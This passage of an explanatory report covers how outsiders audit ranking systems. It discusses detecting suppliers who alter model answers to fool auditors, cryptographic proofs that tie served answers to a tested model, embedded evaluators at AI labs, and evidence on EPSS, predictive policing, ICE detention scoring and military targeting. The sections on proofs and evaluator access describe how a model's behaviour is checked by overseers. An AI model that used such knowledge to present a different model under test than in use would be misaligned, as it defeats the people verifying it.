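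The auditor can do better with information that the audited body doesn't control. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues studied auditors who already know the right answers to some cases. Altering answers to hide an unfair gap tends to make them less accurate, so an auditor can detect a large enough deception. Suppose a supplier says its model is right 85% of the time, but it gets only 78% of an auditor's 500 private cases right. Chance would almost never produce a shortfall that large. The supplier may have altered the answers, or the auditor's cases may be harder than usual, so the result is a reason to investigate further.

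The private cases have to stay hidden from the audited body. The same paper shows that an auditor who relies on a public dataset is easy to fool, because the audited body can work out what the auditor expects to see. Missing outcomes also limit this method in triage. Scores that real people received are usually the better defence there, because using them doesn't require knowing who was really urgent.

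### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can replace some of this investigation. The provider first publishes a commitment, a string calculated from the model's weights that the provider cannot later match to different weights. It then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the stated input. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents this as a more reliable way to identify a model than judging from its output.

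If test answers and live answers both carry proofs tied to the same commitment, the auditor knows that they came from the same model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that outside evaluators otherwise have no way to confirm this. Three systems released in November 2026 show how close such proofs are to practical use:

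| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic, with university and company partners | MoonMath.ai | An independent researcher |
| Model in the main test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion |
| Cost of a proof | 72 to 94 times ordinary running, per GPU | 41 to 50 times | 450 seconds of GPU time |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB | 8 MB |
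| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, but part of the argument is unfinished |

The multiples in the cost row are not directly comparable, because each developer measured against a different way of running the model. Checking a proof takes much less computation than making one. Checking takes 17 seconds for FlashProve on 24 processor threads and 19 seconds for Sable on a single core.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the cost of proving a request of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) at 6.4 cents. An auditor could therefore have 1,000 randomly chosen answers proved for about $64, as long as the provider did not know in advance which ones. But each proof leaks a little information about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. He recommends Sable for auditors and for models whose weights are already public.

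The proofs also differ in how much of a reply they cover. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. His own system covers the whole reply, including where it stops. Solberg is a competitor of FlashProve, but his claims about it are specific and concern a published design.

Both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic before proving anything, so a hospital would have to use the converted version. In Solberg's test, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86% of positions. Converted Qwen3 models stayed within two percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks, but a hospital should still repeat its own triage tests after the conversion.

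FlashProve-Next avoids conversion by checking random parts of the ordinary computation, but it tolerates some deviation. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in a category, or replace almost half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Song shows that lowering this tolerance to 10% makes a proof require about 6.6 times as many resources.

Most triage models are far smaller than these language models. For a benefit score that adds up a few dozen weights, proving that the score was calculated correctly should take much less computation. Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output. The auditor would still have to check that the input matched the patient's record and that staff used the result.

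### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor can also go inside the company and watch the system in use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks that depend on the procedures and controls around it. The same is true of triage, where thresholds and data feeds can matter as much as the model.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. METR publishes its own results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

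That power mattered from the first weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they can use the table to see which parts.

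OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise.

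Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It also sees the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

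Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

These arrangements are too new to serve as a standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no agreed rules on what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

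### What buyers of triage systems could require

Hospitals and public agencies could put similar terms in their contracts with suppliers. Few would need evaluators on site for months, since a triage model is usually much simpler than the systems at Anthropic or OpenAI. The following terms would cover most of the checks described here:

- The supplier gives notice of every change to the model, its settings or its data feeds, and keeps a dated log.
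- The system stores its version number and inputs with every score.
- An outside auditor may query a test copy with the live settings, and rerun a random sample of real cases on it.
- The supplier may remove trade secrets from the auditor's report but not error rates, and the auditor may state what is missing.
- The auditor may publish after a fixed period, even if the supplier has not corrected the faults.

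The last term needs a firm date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if a ranking under-triages patients, every week of delay puts more of them at risk, so the hospital should learn of the finding immediately.

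A single hospital may have little leverage over a supplier with hundreds of customers, so buyers would do better to negotiate together. Buyers also have a conflict of interest, because an audit that finds problems would embarrass them as well as the supplier. The contract should therefore let the auditor publish without the buyer's approval. Outsiders who obtain a public body's contract through a freedom-of-information request can see whether it includes a right to compare the test copy with the live system. If it doesn't, they should ask how anyone checked that the two were the same.

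## Rankings of security threats

Contract terms help only when the audited body is willing to give an auditor access. Police forces, border agencies and armies rarely are, and security exemptions in freedom of information, data protection and AI laws let them refuse.

The people ranked may not know that a ranking exists. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page summarises a September 2026 report by 404 Media. According to the report, secretive US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

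Opponents also adapt. Smugglers change their routes when too many of them get caught, so a model's good record against last year's smugglers is weak evidence of how well it will do against next year's. Patients, by contrast, don't change their symptoms to fool a hospital's model.

Missing outcomes are a bigger problem for security threats than in most other triage, because the response is usually meant to stop the threat from being carried out. Real threats are also very rare, which limits what even a cooperative agency can prove.

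### The arithmetic of rare threats

Suppose an agency lets an auditor plant 300 invented threats, and the system catches them all. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%, but can't say that it is zero. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted threats, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted threats with no misses.

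This assumes that the planted threats are independent and resemble real ones. If the 300 are minor variations on ten scenarios, the auditor may learn little more from them than from ten tests, and the limit rises to 26%.

Past records are less informative than planted threats because real threats are rare. If one case in 10,000 is a real threat, 100,000 records contain about ten. A ranking that caught all ten could still have a miss rate of 26%. To match the evidence from 300 planted threats, the auditor would need about three million records. Estimating a gap in recall between two groups to within 10 percentage points takes about 160 real threats, or 1.6 million records, from each group.

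Random checks below the cutoff don't help much either. Say the system flags 1,000 of the 100,000 records and catches seven of the ten threats. The other three are somewhere among the remaining 99,000. An auditor who checks 1,000 of those at random has only a 3% chance of finding even one.

Precision in this example is only 0.7%, yet the ranking does 70 times as well as chance. A very low hit rate alone therefore does not show that a threat ranking is bad, but it does mean 993 people or places get attention they did not need.

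### What outsiders have been able to test

| Setting | Evidence available | What outsiders could measure | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | Public scores and a public list of exploited flaws | Recall at a chosen cutoff | Attacks that nobody recorded |
| Predictive policing | A published algorithm, exposed predictions and police records | Which areas the software selected and, in one city, its precision | Crimes that nobody reported |
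| Immigration detention | Rules and case records released after a lawsuit | How the rules changed and how staff responded | What detained people would have done if released |
| Military decision support | Anonymous testimony and official statements | Almost nothing | Error rates, or which strikes relied on a ranking |

### Software vulnerabilities

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known software flaw within 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST, the association of security response teams that publishes EPSS, does not share the data, model or code. But anyone can download the scores for any past day, so an auditor can compare old scores with later attacks.

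Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, examined 38,368 flaws published between mid-March and the end of 2025. They selected the top 5%, or 1,919 flaws, by score 30 days after publication. They then counted how many flaws entered the public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities maintained by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in the next 180 days.

Only 40 flaws did, about one in 1,000. EPSS had put 16 of them in its top 5%, while random selection would have caught two. CVSS, a widely used rating of how severe a flaw is, caught five. For flaws published in the first three months of 2026, EPSS caught three of 11 and CVSS four. This doesn't show that EPSS got worse, because the 95% intervals for its recall overlap. If the flaws are independent, the interval is 25% to 57% in the first period and 6% to 61% in the second.

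The comparison also depends on how the auditor breaks ties. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, and in the 2025 data 3,743 flaws were tied at 9.8 for the last 1,678 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave priority to flaws published earlier. With other tie-breaking rules, CVSS could have made between three and nine catches in 2025, but EPSS would still have caught more. In early 2026 the range was one to five, so the choice of rule could have reversed the result. An auditor of any ranking with coarse scores should ask how the system breaks ties, because even a rule that seemed unimportant may determine which cases get attention.

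The test left out flaws already in the catalogue on day 30. The 2025 data had 92 of these, more than twice the 40 added later, so the result is weak evidence about the flaws attackers exploited fastest. When Martinuz and Ceravolo used scores from day 7 instead, EPSS caught 23 of 60.

The catalogue is also incomplete. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, while the catalogue listed only about 1,500 in total at the end of 2025. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (NIST, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency, warns that such lists may not be comprehensive and that some EPSS values are known to be inaccurate. It adds that measuring performance properly requires industry data.

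EPSS's developers have more of that data, but outsiders can't check their results against it. In June 2026, Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced version 5, which scored 0.633 on the company's own measure, up from 0.514 for version 4. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested only version 4. The first flaws scored by version 5 won't have full 180-day outcomes until mid-December 2026, so outside evidence will always lag behind the version in use.

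### Predictive policing

PredPol was one of the most widely used crime-prediction programs in the United States. Every day it used the type, place and time of past crimes to select 500-by-500-foot squares for police to patrol. Because its developers published the algorithm, Lum and Isaac could run it on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California (*To predict and serve?*, 2016).

To judge the results, they needed an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. They combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

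Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. They also simulated what would happen if police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As those extra crimes entered its data, the algorithm assigned more and more of the predicted crime to the places it had already picked. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows that a feedback loop is possible but not that one occurred.

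Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime and that people don't use drugs only at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the researchers chose drugs because a survey was available for comparison, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. These answers are reasonable, but the experiment tested a copy of the algorithm on one kind of crime and did not examine predictions that police had received.

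Outsiders got the crime predictions by accident, when Gizmodo found millions of them on an unsecured server linked from the Los Angeles police website. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 police and sheriff's departments and found that they fell disproportionately on areas with more Black, Latino and poor residents. The journalists filed more than 100 records requests to find out how police used the predictions, but only 11 agencies provided at least some of the necessary data.

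PredPol's founders did their own research in Los Angeles and found about the same rate of arrests of people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the places to patrol. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both may have relied on the same skewed records.

One department eventually supplied enough data to test accuracy. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported to police. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime in type, location and shift, a precision below 0.5%.

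That figure is hard to interpret because the article does not give a hit rate for randomly chosen boxes. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or nearly 700 boxes, so a random box would also rarely contain a crime during one shift. The software may therefore have beaten chance and still been useless to patrol officers. It generated around 80 predictions a day in a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes of any type in a day during the period.

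Plainfield suited this test because its police said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols. The journalists also removed the 129 predictions where a patrol car had happened to visit. Deterrence therefore can't explain the low hit rate, though unreported crime might explain some of it. PredPol, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) calls the wider record of predictive policing mixed, but cites strong evidence for concentrating patrols on known crime hot spots. A department considering predictive policing software should ask for proof that it identifies hot spots better than a simple map of past crimes does.

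### Immigration detention

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to detain the people it arrests. The tool is supposed to estimate whether they will abscond or endanger the public. For *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained the tool's rules through records requests and a lawsuit, which together took more than six years. The Department of Homeland Security at first claimed to have no records on how the tool calculated risk. After a settlement in January 2017, it released the scoring rules and their changes over time, training materials, summary results for 1.4 million assessments and full details of 2,500.

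The records show that ICE adjusted the tool to match its staff's decisions. Supervisors could override a recommendation that conflicted with local detention policy, and often did. ICE then changed scores and thresholds to reduce the number of overrides, which moved some characteristics from low risk to moderate risk. An auditor who saw only the falling override rate might have concluded that supervisors were learning to trust the tool. *Punishing With Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) found that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people over time.

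Evans and Koulish also asked for the data that justified the risk factors and their weights, but received none. They conclude that the system is unconstitutional. Readers may want to check that argument, because Evans and Koulish had sued the department. They have put the released documents in a public repository.

By the time they published, ICE had changed the tool again. On 5 June 2017 it removed release from the recommendations, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date, using a version of the regression discontinuity design with time in place of a score. The share of people released fell from around 10% to around 5%. Before the change, officers had overridden recommendations to release well over half the time, but they almost never overrode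 recommendations to detain.

ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds on the same day, so the effect reflects all the changes combined. The data had no demographic information, so Hausman could not compare groups. As with bail, outcomes are missing for everyone who stayed in detention.

The Intercept (2020) reported on a lawsuit in which two civil rights groups alleged that ICE's New York office had rigged the tool to detain virtually everyone. That spring, a federal judge ordered the office to stop applying a policy of refusing release.

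### Military decision support

Armies use AI to sort intelligence and suggest targets, but no outsider has had the scores, case records or outcomes needed to audit these systems. Most of what the public knows comes from journalists' sources and the armies themselves.

The most detailed account appeared in April 2024, when the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked as many as 37,000. The number depended on where commanders set the threshold. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

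According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. At that rate, around 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been wrongly marked. But the check measured only precision, and the army itself decided which names were correct. Outsiders can't repeat the check or tell whether the sample resembled the people later attacked. Groups such as Airwars document civilian deaths from public sources, but they can't tell which strikes began with a score.

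Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one US Army corps correctly identified tanks in images 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme. These figures came from the military and are out of date. They measure how well the software recognises an object, which is only one part of deciding what to attack first.

### Substitutes for a public audit

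Inspectors with security clearance can examine inputs and thresholds that an agency will not publish. In 2009 the US Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had failed to nominate suspects to the terrorist watchlist in 15% of the 216 terrorism investigations sampled, and had kept about 24,000 people on the list because of outdated or irrelevant information. The watchlist was not an AI ranking, but the inspector checked for both misses and false alarms, which few outsiders could have done.

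The public has to trust such inspectors without seeing most of their evidence, so their independence matters. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Pentagon. An inspector also needs access to individual cases and the statistical skills to analyse them, because reviewing policies and paperwork will not reveal a miss rate.

Authorised covert tests can measure misses directly. At American airports, government testers pose as passengers and try to carry fake weapons or explosives past screeners who don't know about the test. ABC News reported in 2015 that screeners had missed 67 of 70 such items. Seventy tests were enough to show that the miss rate was high (95% interval 88% to 99%), but it would take far more to show that a system misses very rarely.

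An agency could test a threat ranking the same way by planting invented records among real ones. A few officials would know which were fake and withdraw them before anyone acted on them. The agency should add staff time for the test so the planted cases don't push out real ones. Testers can also change their tactics after each round, as real opponents would, which makes this the best available check on how well a system performs against people trying to evade it.

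Covert tests are useful only if someone acts on the results. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office found that the airport security agency had put nine weaknesses from its covert tests into a formal process for fixing them, but had not yet formally resolved any.

Delayed release lets outsiders check old rankings once the information is less sensitive. The agency would have to keep the scores, thresholds and outcomes, and commit to a release date in advance. It could also publish a hash of each month's records straight away, so outsiders could later confirm that nobody had altered them. But a finding may come too late to help the people affected, as happened with the detention tool.

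### The case for secrecy

Security agencies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Publishing a ranking's inputs makes it easier to game and may expose an informant or an intercepted channel. Publishing error rates can also be dangerous. If an agency announced that its scanners usually missed a certain type of explosive, attackers would know what to use, and they may need only one miss to succeed.

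But secrecy offers less protection than it seems to. In 2002 Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, then students at MIT, pointed out that a terrorist group could probe a secret passenger-screening system without knowing how it worked, by sending its members on harmless flights. Members who were never picked for extra searches could then carry out the attack. Chakrabarti and Strauss argued for more random searches, which nobody can learn to avoid.

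Scores can remain useful after they are published. Attackers can read EPSS scores as easily as defenders can, yet in 2025 EPSS identified eight times as many later-exploited flaws as chance would have. EPSS may be unusually robust because it updates daily and relies partly on evidence that attackers can't easily hide, such as published exploit code.

Agencies also keep secrets that would be of little use to an opponent. Evans and Koulish found that ICE did not show the detention tool's results to the immigration judges who reviewed its decisions, or to the people detained. Because of an error in the tool's rules, ICE wrongly told some people that they had no right to a review. Showing them the result would not have helped anyone evade arrest, but it could have helped their lawyers find the error.

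Zaccour and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues' argument that giving auditors access is feasible and makes the audited body more credible. For a security agency, access could depend on the risk. Cleared inspectors would see the current inputs, thresholds and weaknesses. The public would learn what the ranking predicts, how many people it flags and who has tested it. The agency would publish the miss rates once it had repaired the faults or a set deadline had passed. Without the deadline, it could keep a bad result secret by leaving the fault unrepaired.
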